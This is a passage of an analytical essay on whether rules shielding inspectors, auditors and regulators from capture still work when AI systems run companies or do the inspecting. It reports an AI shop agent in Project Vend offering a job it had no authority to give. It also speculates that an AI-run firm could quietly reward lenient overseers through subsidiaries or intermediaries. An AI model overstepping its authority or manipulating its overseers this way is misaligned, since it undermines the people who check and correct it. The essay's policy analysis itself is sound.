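# Which rules protecting overseers assume human channels of influence

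## Overseers, insulation rules and channels of influence

Overseers, such as inspectors, auditors and regulators, check an organization and report or correct its faults on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. The organization has an interest in what they write, so legislators and professional bodies have created insulation rules to stop it from influencing them. Some rules bar former inspectors from working for a firm they inspected for a year or two. Others replace an auditor after a fixed number of years, cap an auditor's income from any one client, protect an agency's budget, or allow a government to dismiss the agency's head only for stated faults. Each rule blocks a channel of influence, which is a way for the organization to change what its overseer does.

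The people who drafted these rules had in mind human managers trying to win over human inspectors. That assumption may soon fit some organizations badly. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies on a trial basis. An AI-run organization here means one in which AI systems make most of the everyday decisions, whoever owns it or signs for it. Some insulation rules would work against such an organization as well as they do now, but others depend on a human being the one who tries to influence the overseer.

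### One inspector and one valve

Take an invented case. A government inspector visits a chemical plant and finds a pressure-relief valve that has probably corroded shut. If she reports it, the plant must stop production for repairs. Five things could keep the valve out of her report:

- **Future employment.** The plant's owner pays its safety managers twice her salary, and she hopes to apply next year.
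- **Personal familiarity.** She has inspected this plant for nine years and likes its manager, who promises to replace the valve by spring.
- **Fees.** Her agency charges plants for each inspection, and this owner is its largest payer.
- **Budgets.** Legislators from the plant's district vote on the rest of the agency's money.
- **Removal.** A minister can dismiss the head of the agency, who in turn can move her to another post.

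All of this can work without anyone mentioning the valve, because she can see where her interests lie. The usual rules therefore restrict the job, the fee or the dismissal without requiring proof of a deal.

Economists call it capture when an overseer ends up serving the organization it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known statement of the idea, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, giving politicians votes and money in return. The inspector's case is capture in the narrow sense defined in Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006), in which a regulated firm manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it. The review distinguishes this from a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention.

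In *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), whose title means "silver or lead", Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella modeled groups that can threaten officials as well as bribe them. A threat is cheap because the group doesn't have to carry it out if the official complies, whereas it does have to pay a bribe. Threats also discourage able people from taking public office.

### When an overseer reports

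A line of arithmetic shows how these pressures act on the inspector. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no study. She reports the valve when

m × B > C + L

Here m is how strongly she believes the fault exists, from 0 to 1, and B is the value she places on reporting a real fault. C is the burden of reporting in time, paperwork and argument. L is what she gains, or the loss she avoids, by being lenient, so a job offer and a threat of dismissal both count toward L.

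Suppose that B is 100 and C is 20. When L is zero, she reports whenever m is above 0.2. If the hoped-for job makes leniency worth 50 to her, she reports only when m is above 0.7. So if she thinks it 60% likely that the valve has failed, she reports the fault in the first case but not in the second, although she has seen the same valve. When L is 80, she does not report even if she is certain.

The five familiar kinds of rule work mainly by lowering L. Rotation does a little more, since a new inspector has not spent nine years learning to trust the manager. But an organization can also try to change m. Suppose the rules have reduced L to zero. The plant's engineers give the inspector a forty-page analysis concluding that the valve still opens under load, and her belief in the fault drops from 0.6 to 0.15. The left side of the inequality is now 15, less than the 20 on the right, so she does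 not report the fault, even though she has accepted nothing and broken no rule.

Lowering m is not wrong in itself. If the analysis is sound, she has avoided a pointless shutdown, and an overseer who refused to listen to evidence would be a bad one. Lowering m does harm when the analysis is false or leaves out the tests that went badly, and hiring bans and fee limits don't distinguish sound analysis from misleading analysis. The plant can also influence her by raising C. If it gives her so many records that C for writing up the fault rises from 20 to 70, she needs the same 0.7 that the job offer produced.

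Some evidence suggests that influence on belief matters in practice, at least where governments write rules for AI companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the channels of influence that industry uses in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (influence over researchers) in 10 and information management in 9. Most of these act on what officials hear and think about. Where money is involved, as in research funding, it need not go to the official.

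A larger count, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), points the same way. They sorted capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The two most frequent categories were influence over discourse and knowledge, and evasion of existing law. They caution that the study does not measure how much capture occurs. News coverage also favors what reporters can easily see over things like a quiet understanding about a future job. Both studies support the view that belief is a real target, but they do not show that it matters more than money, and neither examined the narrower case of influence on an inspector's finding.

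### Four questions to ask of a rule

Whether a rule written for humans still works when AI systems are involved depends on what it takes for granted. Four questions bring that out:

1. Who must the influencer be? Some rules apply to any company, others only to a person with a particular state of mind.
2. What must pass between the parties? It may be money, a job, a gift or a contract, and a rule about gifts does nothing about arguments.
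3. What must the overseer want? A ban on job offers matters only if the overseer could want a job.
4. Which side does the rule bind? A duty on the overseer can hold even when nobody can punish the influencer.

The main US federal bribery law is section 201 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*. Anyone who corruptly gives, offers or promises "anything of value" to a public official, directly or indirectly, with intent to influence an official act, commits a crime. So does an official who corruptly seeks or accepts anything of value in return for being influenced. The maximum penalty is fifteen years in prison, and a court may add a fine of three times the bribe's value or more and a bar on holding federal office. A lesser offense in the same section covers gifts made "for or because of" an official act and carries up to two years. In its archived manual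 page *Bribery Of Public Officials*, the U.S. Department of Justice uses the term true bribery only for the more serious offense.

The law at first appears to cover a broad range of influencers. Under the Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes, "whoever" includes corporations and companies as well as individuals. An AI-run company is still a company, so the word covers it, but the list does not include an AI system by itself.

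A bribe must involve something of value, and this requirement is also broad. It covers an offer to benefit a third person or organization, so a donation to the inspector's favorite charity can count. The forty-page analysis is not a bribe, though a false one might break other laws.

The law assumes that a benefit could matter to the official. An AI system that read the plant's sensor data for the agency would have no salary to improve and no relatives to help. The definition of a public official covers officers, employees and persons acting for the United States. This clearly includes the human officials who run the system, but it is doubtful whether it includes the software itself.

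Section 201 applies to both the giver and the taker of a bribe, and the guilt of each depends on their own corrupt intent. An inspector who knowingly takes a bribe from an AI-run company to stay silent is therefore guilty even if no human at the company ever thought about her.

#### Finding corrupt intent in an AI system's offer

The law is harder to apply to the giver. Suppose the plant's AI system, with instructions to keep production running, works out that inspectors who expect consulting contracts write milder reports, and sends this inspector a friendly offer. If a manager told it to do so, the law applies easily, because the manager acted indirectly, through a tool. If a manager saw the message and did not stop it, a prosecutor can still examine what that manager intended. US courts usually convict a company by attributing to it what an employee or agent did and intended in the course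 of the work. If nobody saw the message, the only candidate for that employee or agent is the software.

Lawyers often treat a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which settles who must pay when the program causes damage. It does not establish the corrupt purpose that a bribery charge requires, because an owner can be responsible for an instrument's effects without having intended them. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) mentions but leaves aside a concern that also applies to bribery, which is whether companies controlled by software make fraud too hard to police "because fraud requires human intent".

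Prosecutors could instead charge the lesser offense, which omits the word "corruptly". They would still have to show that the company gave the contract for or because of an official act, which means proving the company's reasons. Records of the system's instructions and reasoning might be evidence of those reasons, but it is an open question whether a court would accept a program's recorded reasons as the company's own.

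### How far a company can do without people

How serious this gap is depends on how many humans remain. A company can hand over its decisions gradually, and the table gives a rough scale, again as an illustration.

| Degree | What humans do | Whose intent a prosecutor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Directors approve decisions that AI systems prepare | The directors' |
| Supervision | Managers set goals and limits, and step in when something looks wrong | That of the managers who set the goals or ignored a warning |
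| Nominal control | A few humans hold titles or memberships but cannot in practice change anything | Perhaps nobody's |
| No human in charge | Software decides, and the company has no members, directors or human managers | At most the founder's, at the time of founding |

A company can move down this scale without any formal step. Directors who approve four hundred recommendations in an afternoon exercise control in name only, whatever the minutes record. The board's legal status stays the same, however, and for most purposes the inspector treats it as the same board.

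Bayern has argued since *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that the lower half of the scale does not need new legislation. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a US business form whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract called the operating agreement. In Bayern's method, a founder sets up an LLC as its only member and has it adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as a given software system decides. The founder then transfers the system's hardware and any intellectual property to the company, and withdraws. This leaves a company with no members that is bound by its operating agreement to do what the software determines.

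Such a company would have what Bayern calls a thin form of legal personhood. It could own property, enter contracts, hire agents, hold shares in other companies, and sue. The 2014 essay pointed out that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account without a bank. So a company with nobody in charge could still offer the inspector a consulting contract, pay her agency's fees, or hire her former boss to call her.

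Matthew Scherer is the main critic. By Bayern's account, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) argues that an LLC stops being an LLC once its last member leaves, because statutes such as New York's define an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Scherer adds that courts would reject a result as absurd as an LLC without members. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions, and that several states already allow LLCs without members for limited purposes. Virginia, for example, lets founders create an LLC that starts with no members. The uniform act that many states follow does dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as allowing the operating agreement to change that period. Even dissolution only starts a winding-up phase, which can last for years.

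Both men are predicting what judges would do. Scherer may well be right, but it may not matter much, because Bayern has fallback designs. Two LLCs can own each other, so that each formally has a member. Or a founder can recruit 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no. Bayern (2019) asked, on the University of Oxford's law faculty blogs, whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands who have no power. Since US states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that formed it, one permissive state would be enough. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whom Bayern quotes, considered the prospect so dangerous that human survival might depend on rejecting it.

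A regulator could still inspect Bayern's company, a customer could sue it and the state could dissolve it. But with no human inside the company, several of the sanctions that help enforce insulation rules are lost, since nobody can imprison a company or bar it from public office. A fine still works, provided that the company has money. But Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can split one business among many thinly funded ones. An owner could let the entity that made the offer go bankrupt and carry on with the others.

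State legislatures are moving in both directions. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) noted that several states had changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code. The Delaware proposal would go further. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), it would give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and answer lawsuits in an officially supervised trial scheme. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a state plan would require a single human. One human is better than none for a prosecutor, but if that person only lends a name, the company belongs in the table's third row.

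Idaho and Utah prohibit recognizing AI as a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also lists North Dakota and Tennessee, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reads the North Dakota law as only a general definition of "person". These laws do less than they appear to because, as Liebman points out, the Idaho and Utah statutes don't change corporate personhood, and an AI system that runs a corporation does not need to be a legal person if the corporation already is one.

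Newer bills come closer to addressing influence by AI systems. One before the Ohio Legislature, as introduced, would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in a company. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474* contains the same ban and would also stop AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts. Read literally, "controlling" could cover software that pays a company's bills. But neither bill clearly covers a board that approves whatever the software recommends. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026), who oppose AI personhood altogether, recommend control by natural persons, among other measures, but this would help an overseer only if those people actually exercised control.

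### What overseers lose when organizations stop needing people

The problem of the missing human may go beyond prosecution. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers cannot mistreat them beyond a certain point, and officials and police officers can refuse an order. If AI systems take over the work, the second kind of influence fades, and the first weakens because people have less to bargain with.

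The paper's main historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to answer to them less. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns states, not companies, and the paper argues from incentives without measurements of its own. The paper accepts that humans might keep their formal positions throughout, but says that oversight boards that remain in place might still struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy.

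Two parts of the argument bear directly on insulation rules. First, people can lose influence without anyone planning it. Competition pushes firms to delegate to AI, and firms that delegate more push out those that delegate less. A law that requires proof of a corrupt purpose will rarely apply to this process. Second, it is risky to rely on one institution to restrain another. If AI-run companies drift away from the public interest and the state responds with stronger regulators, protecting that interest depends entirely on the regulators, while the state that employs them faces the same pressure to automate.

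Kulveit and colleagues also mention that governments may see an advantage in AI officials, which do not take bribes or build up personal power if their operators control them successfully. An AI overseer without private wants is hard to bribe, but for the same reason it has no personal convictions that would lead it to defy a superior who tells it to drop a finding.

The dependence on people also affects what an inspector can learn. At the chemical plant, she may have looked at the valve because a maintenance worker told her to. Workers pass on information about the organizations they work in, and some of them live downwind. A plant run by AI systems has fewer such people, so she starts out with a weaker belief that there is a fault and becomes convinced more slowly, even if nobody has offered her anything. The AI systems could in principle give her the same warning, but someone would have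 to make them do it, and the plant's owner has little reason to do so voluntarily.

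## Future employment

The hope of a future job is one of the most closely studied influences on inspectors, but a plant run by AI systems has few jobs to offer. Bans on taking such jobs mostly apply to the person leaving the agency, so they still work fairly well when no human runs the hiring company. But they have older weaknesses that such a company could easily exploit.

### A job nobody has offered

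The inspector in the invented case earns $90,000, and the plant's owner pays its safety managers $180,000. Nobody at the company has talked to her about a job, but two of her former colleagues now work there, and neither of them shut down one of its plants. She guesses that a mild report would raise her chance of being hired from 20% to 30%. An extra 10% chance of earning $90,000 more is worth about $9,000 a year to her, and this is part of L, the gain from leniency in the reporting model. A prosecutor would have no offer to point to, since the company may not even know that she is interested.

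An inspector who hopes to work for the owner can also become stricter. The owner may want safety managers who know how inspectors think and can fix a fault before the next visit. In that case, a record of finding corroded valves is her best reference.

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires an official who is negotiating for a job with a company to stay out of matters in which that company has a financial interest. The duty begins with the negotiation, so it doesn't cover an inspector who only hopes for a job there. The post-employment bans affect her indirectly, by delaying the job or making it worth less.

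Moves from government to senior corporate jobs are common enough to sustain officials' hopes of getting one. Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo report in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies had worked in government. Of the 500 companies, 298 had at least one such person. More than a third of the 495 joined less than two years after leaving government. But few or none came from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Aviation Administration, and only 128 stayed in the sector they had worked on in government. The count covers only directors and senior executives, so it would miss an inspector who became a plant's safety manager.

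### Three bans and their wording

US laws of this kind go back to at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Today they mostly restrict what former employees may say to the officials they used to work with.

**Contact with the old agency.** Under section 207(c) of title 18, senior employees of the executive branch may not, for one year after leaving, knowingly make, "with the intent to influence, any communication to or appearance before" their former agency on behalf of someone else who wants official action. Most career staff are covered only if their base pay was at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees. That threshold was $172,400 in 2021.

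The ban covers every matter before the agency, including those that began after the employee left, but it does not stop her from taking the job. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, give the example of a lawyer who leaves the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, for a law firm. She can't write to the SEC or attend meetings with its staff, but she can tell her new colleagues what to write and what to say there. She can also discuss SEC matters with other agencies and members of Congress. A violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is willful. Other parts of section 207 apply whatever the salary, including one that permanently bars former employees from contacting the government about matters they personally worked on.

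The ban in section 1820(k) of title 12 is stricter because it covers pay itself. Congress passed it in 2004, months after Senate investigators reported that the federal examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington had retired and gone to work for the bank. For one year after leaving the government, a former senior examiner may not knowingly accept compensation as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank she examined or from a company that controls it. The penalty is an order barring her from the banking industry for up to five years, a fine (up to $250,000 as first enacted), or both.

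The ban covers only senior examiners, and few examiners count as senior. Under the joint rule that four banking agencies published in the Federal Register (2005), an examiner must have had continuing, broad and lead responsibility for the particular bank, and must have spent a substantial part of her work on it. She must also have held that role for at least two of her last twelve months at the agency. An examiner who only led a review of the bank's credit risks, or who divided her time among many banks, may join a bank she examined the day after she leaves the agency. An agency's head can also waive the ban case by case. The draft rule drew only two comments, one of them from the banks' trade association, which endorsed it without asking for changes.

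**Top finance jobs at an audited company.** Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, restricts the audit firm rather than the auditor who changes jobs. The firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or anyone "in an equivalent position" worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. In effect, the firm must complete one annual audit without that person. SEC rules of 2003 extended the list to other roles with influence over the financial statements, such as directors and treasurers. An auditor may still join the client's sales department immediately, or become its finance chief if the company changes auditors.

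### Evidence from federal payrolls

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao used the salary threshold in section 207(c) to study officials' hopes of a later job while they were still in office. They obtained yearly pay records for the civilian federal workforce from 2004 to 2021, about 21.9 million in all. Only officials who care about private employment have a reason to avoid the threshold, and some might turn down a raise that would take them past it. Enough such decisions would leave a cluster of salaries just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

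The size of the raise she would refuse depends on what the ban would cost her. In the simplest version of their model:

share of pay given up = (λ × θ × τ) / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ is how attractive private pay is compared with government pay, and τ is the share of private earnings lost to the ban. Dividing by r − μ, the discount rate minus the growth rate of wages, converts the yearly loss into a lifetime one. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 1.2 for θ, 0.03 for τ and 0.06 for r − μ, she would give up 6% of her pay to stay below the threshold. If no private employer would ever hire her, λ is zero and she has no reason to refuse the raise.

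The figures here are from the draft of October 16, 2023. Xiao (2025) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*. For each of 166 agencies, the researchers estimated how salaries would have been distributed without the threshold, allowing for the way federal employees bunch at the top of their pay grades. They found significant clustering in 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In those agencies, about half of the staff affected by the threshold responded to it, and the person on the margin gave up $6,388 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. When the researchers tested a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found clustering in only two agencies.

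That half applies only to people whose pay would otherwise have put them just above the pay threshold, and only 4.3% of employees in the 33 agencies were ever within $5,000 below it. The other 133 agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, showed no clear clustering, so an SEC lawyer may be a more typical case than an inspector of chemical plants.

The SEC provides the best check that the ban causes the clustering. Its staff were exempt from the ban from 2003 until April 2014, after the SEC asked in June 2013 to end the exemption. Salaries clustered below the threshold from 2014 to 2021 but not before. Across the government, staff who stopped short of the threshold had earned nearly 30% more promotions than comparable staff, so they were no weaker than their colleagues. After leaving, they were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists.

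#### Effects on enforcement

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then compared SEC enforcement lawyers within $5,000 of the threshold from 2010 to 2017. After 2014, the option of a private job was worth less to lawyers just above the threshold than to those just below it. If the hope of such a job makes lawyers lenient, those above the threshold should have become relatively stricter, and they did. Among lawyers in the same office and year, the probability of filing at least one enforcement action rose by 35 percentage points for those above the threshold relative to those below, which is about as large as the average probability in the sample. The difference was clear for contested cases and for allegations of fraud, but not for settlements.

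Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe this as an increase in enforcement, but in their simplest comparison, lawyers below the line became 40 points less likely to file a case after 2014, while those above it hardly changed. The share of lawyers just below the line also rose from 64% to 94%, so the later results for those above it rest on fewer than a hundred yearly records. The lawyers who stayed above the line may never have wanted to leave, and might enforce the law strictly with or without a ban. The study is good evidence that officials protect their options for private-sector work, but weaker evidence that a ban changes how a given official does her job.

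#### What a longer ban would do

To estimate the effect of other policies, the researchers added a choice of leniency to the model. Lenient officials earn more in later private jobs but risk being caught and punished. In the model, lengthening the ban from one year to two reduces leniency by only 0.5% on average and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%, while the pay that officials would sacrifice to avoid the ban almost doubles. At the SEC, the model predicts slightly more leniency, because officials who give up more salary have more to recover from a future employer. Abolishing the ban would raise average leniency by 1.7%.

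Earlier drafts gave different numbers. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of a talk that April, reports 13 responsive agencies instead of 33 and a 2% fall in leniency when the restriction is doubled. The effect of a longer ban is small in both versions.

*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), a shorter article for a general audience, suggests that closer monitoring of regulators could achieve more. In its model, doubling the expected cost of leniency halves leniency and reduces recruitment by 4.1%. The halving follows almost automatically from the assumption that the cost rises with the square of leniency, so it should not count as a measurement of what monitoring can do. The underlying reason is still sound, because an official can avoid a salary threshold by refusing a raise, but she can't avoid a colleague who rechecks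 a valve she inspected.

Studies of other bans suggest similar avoidance. In the studies that Kalmenovitz and colleagues review, a one-year ban adopted in 2007 made the congressional staff it covered less likely to become lobbyists, but demand for staff it didn't cover rose to match. Longer cooling-off periods for state lawmakers did not significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists. Bans can also discourage people from entering public life. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures and more elections went uncontested after states adopted such laws. This evidence concerns politicians, and inspectors may respond differently.

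### Whether companies hire the lenient or the strict

A ban on officials taking private jobs makes sense if companies reward leniency. But if companies mainly reward skill, as the "schooling" view holds, officials regulate strictly to become more employable, and a ban removes one of their reasons to do so.

Several studies support the schooling hypothesis. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later left for private practice had on the whole enforced the law more aggressively. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), found more movement between bank regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is hard to explain if banks mainly hire people who have gone easy on them. In *Navigating the Revolving Door* (2025), Duchin, Kalmenovitz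 and Wang, one of whom also worked on the payroll study, report that senior federal regulators who move between government and industry enforce more strictly than those who don't.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied the companies that do the hiring, following executives of US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry. Firm-specific volatility in the share price fell by about 7.5% in the next quarter, and the firm also borrowed less. These two changes fit a firm that wanted help managing its risks, although the price rise alone could mean that investors expected favors. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years on either side of the hire. However, they could see only public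 enforcement, so they would have missed a bank examiner's private decision to drop a concern.

The strongest evidence for capture comes from studies that match an overseer's decisions to a particular employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might have hoped to work. The patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, in *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), studied credit analysts, who are private overseers of a kind. They found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not the ratings of the other firms they covered.

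These findings may be more consistent than the labels suggest. A patent examiner or an analyst can favor one firm in a decision that few people will check closely, while an SEC lawyer builds a reputation in court cases that the whole profession can follow. An official could also be strict with every company except the one she hopes to join, and she would still look strict in any study that averaged over her cases. The inspector's decision about the valve is more like the patent decision than the court case, because if she leaves the valve out, no public record will show that she considered it.

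Kalmenovitz and colleagues point out a weakness in studies that look back from the eventual job. A lenient regulator may have been sympathetic to business from the start, and her views may have attracted the offer. The same objection applies to strict regulators whom companies hire for their talent. Some companies may want a former official's connections and care little about past conduct. In Japan, high-ranking officials from elite economic ministries were more likely than others to join for-profit firms and brought them measurable gains, according to *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026). A contact ban such as section 207(c) is aimed mainly at the value of a former official's connections.

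### When AI systems run the employer

If an AI-run bank hired its senior examiner a month after she left the regulator, she would be in breach of section 1820(k), as she would with any other bank. The ban depends on what she knowingly accepted and from which company. The bank's reason for making the offer doesn't have to be proved, so the lack of human intent that makes a bribery case hard is not an obstacle here. Section 207(c) requires an intent to influence, but the intent must be the former official's own. Section 206 requires no intent.

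Whether an AI-run company would use the channel is less clear. If it employs few people, λ in the formula falls, and the inspector should have less hope of a job there. This could strengthen or weaken oversight, since she would also lose the career reason to be strict. But a Delaware company that had automated everything else would still have board seats to fill, because the state's corporate law requires directors to be natural persons. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo found that most of the former officials in their sample had joined boards of directors. If the directors only approved what the software recommended, a seat would be more tempting because the work would be well paid and undemanding.

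AI agents have already offered people work and paid them, on a small scale. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent could ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. In a later phase, after an employee reported thefts, the agent offered that employee a job as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay it offered, $10 an hour, was below California's minimum wage. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book and pay people for errands. The people in these cases were not overseers, and the shop's agent seems to have been looking for a guard, not trying to silence a complaint, but it did offer a job to someone who had just reported a problem, without anyone telling it to.

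A company with few jobs to offer could reward a former official in other ways. The table shows how the wording of the three rules applies to four of them during the first year after she leaves.

| Reward | Contact ban, section 207(c) | Examiner pay ban, section 1820(k) | Auditor rule, section 206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting contract | Allowed if she does not contact her old agency for the client | Banned if she works directly on the bank's matters | Allowed unless the role amounts to a top finance post |
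| Investment in her start-up | Allowed on the same condition | Probably allowed unless the money pays for work for the bank | Allowed |
| Job at a sister company | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed if that company does not control the bank | Usually allowed |
| Job at an outside firm that serves the company | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed if she takes no part in the firm's work for the bank | Allowed unless she also fills a top finance post at the company |

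The clearest gap is the exception for sister companies. In the Federal Register, the agencies explain that a senior examiner may work for another subsidiary of the company that owns the bank she examined. Human-run groups can already use this exception, but an AI-run group could set up a new subsidiary to hire her, and if AI systems also managed that subsidiary, it would need hardly any other staff.

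The case is harder to judge if the examiner leaves to found a company that sells compliance software, and the bank's AI system invests $2 million in it. The bank receives shares, and she draws a salary from her own company. An agency could argue that the investment is disguised pay, but the statute lists employees, officers, directors and consultants, and she is none of these at the bank. If she had agreed while still in office to write a mild report in exchange for the investment, she would be guilty of taking a bribe. Without such an agreement, the statute's wording seems to allow the arrangement.

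An AI-run company could use intermediaries to hide who was paying the former official, so that she would not be "knowingly" accepting anything from the bank. But a reward from an unknown source can't have made her more lenient while she was in office, so the company needs her to guess in advance where the money will come from. It could do this by rewarding lenient examiners regularly enough for others to notice. A system that had read every public inspection report could choose the recipients far more consistently than a human recruiter. This scheme is conjecture, but it requires no unlawful offer and no message to anyone still in office.

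AI systems would also increase the influence of the advice that section 207(c) permits. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the detailed rules, counts a message as a former employee's communication only if she intends the agency to attribute it to her. The former SEC lawyer can brief a few colleagues at a law firm, but at an AI-run company she could spend her first month correcting the system that drafts all the company's letters to the SEC. Her knowledge of what persuades her old colleagues would then shape every letter without her contacting any of them.

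### An overseer without a career

Software that examined a bank would have no future job to gain, so the prospect of one couldn't influence the software itself. Sections 207(c) and 1820(k) wouldn't cover a program anyway, because both apply to officers and employees, and section 207(c) also depends on pay.

When software does the inspecting, the hope of a job would matter for the agency officials who choose the system, set the level of risk at which it raises an alarm, and decide which alarms to pursue. If the software reads sensor data from 300 plants, an official who raises that level slightly can keep far more valves from being flagged than an inspector could on a single visit. A company would therefore have more reason to interest her in a future post. Yet a definition like the one for senior bank examiners might not cover her, since she has no lead responsibility for any particular plant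 and may never meet a plant's managers.

A company that sells examination software to a banking agency may hope to sell other products to the banks, which gives it a reason to avoid building a system that banks dislike. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a similar conflict of interest. The cooling-off period in section 1820(k) does not apply to the supplier, because the supplier is neither an officer nor an employee of the agency. Unless its contract with the agency forbids it, the supplier can sign a deal with a bank while the agency is still using its software to examine that bank.

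## Personal familiarity

An inspector who wants no job from the plant's owner may still find it hard to accuse a manager she has known for nine years. He has offered her nothing, but she trusts him because he warned her about a leaking pump in her second year, when he could have kept quiet. She also doesn't want to hurt him, and a shutdown over the valve would cost him his bonus.

Rules against personal familiarity limit how long someone may oversee one organization, or keep overseers away from organizations where they have family ties. Like the hiring bans, they still apply when software runs the company. But their drafters wanted to separate two people, and it is less clear what the rules achieve when one side is a computer system.

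### How closeness changes a report

In the reporting model, the inspector's trust in the manager lowers m, since she takes his word that the valve works. Her reluctance to hurt him adds to L. But her nine years at the plant also lower C, because she knows where the maintenance records are and which of them to doubt. Her experience can also raise m when something is wrong. Rotating inspectors removes both the trust and the knowledge.

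Legal scholar James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) is the best-known account of how closeness can sway an overseer without payment. Kwak defines cultural capture as influence through shared but unstated understandings of the world. He argues that it occurs because regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they look up to, and people in their social circle.

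Kwak draws on experiments in which such ties changed behavior although nobody gained by it. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, even though platoons were assigned at random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how fast the colleague behind them worked, but only if the two often shared shifts. None of these experiments involved a regulator judging a company she had known for years.

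Kwak's closest example to the inspector's case comes from 2010, when staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he thought was a visitor. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the agency that supervised the bank. Agencies station examiners inside the largest banks, which Kwak thinks explains the remark.

An anecdote like this can't show that closeness changed a decision. Kwak accepts that officials may have favored light regulation before the 2008 financial crisis because they found the economic arguments for it convincing. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that the effect is hard to isolate because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes. He also told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture had become less common. The idea is plausible and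 has support from psychology, but nobody has measured how often closeness determines a decision.

Two of Kwak's arguments still matter for insulation rules. The first is that an industry has more reason to rely on cultural influence if the law makes bribes and similar favors difficult. The second is that this influence is hard to reverse, because an official who holds a view partly for its prestige may not know why she holds it.

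Rotation mostly affects the third of Kwak's mechanisms. A new inspector doesn't know the manager, but she may have the same engineering degree and admire the same company. To address the other two, Kwak suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds, having outsiders review an agency's evidence, and appointing internal devil's advocates.

### Limits on years and on relatives

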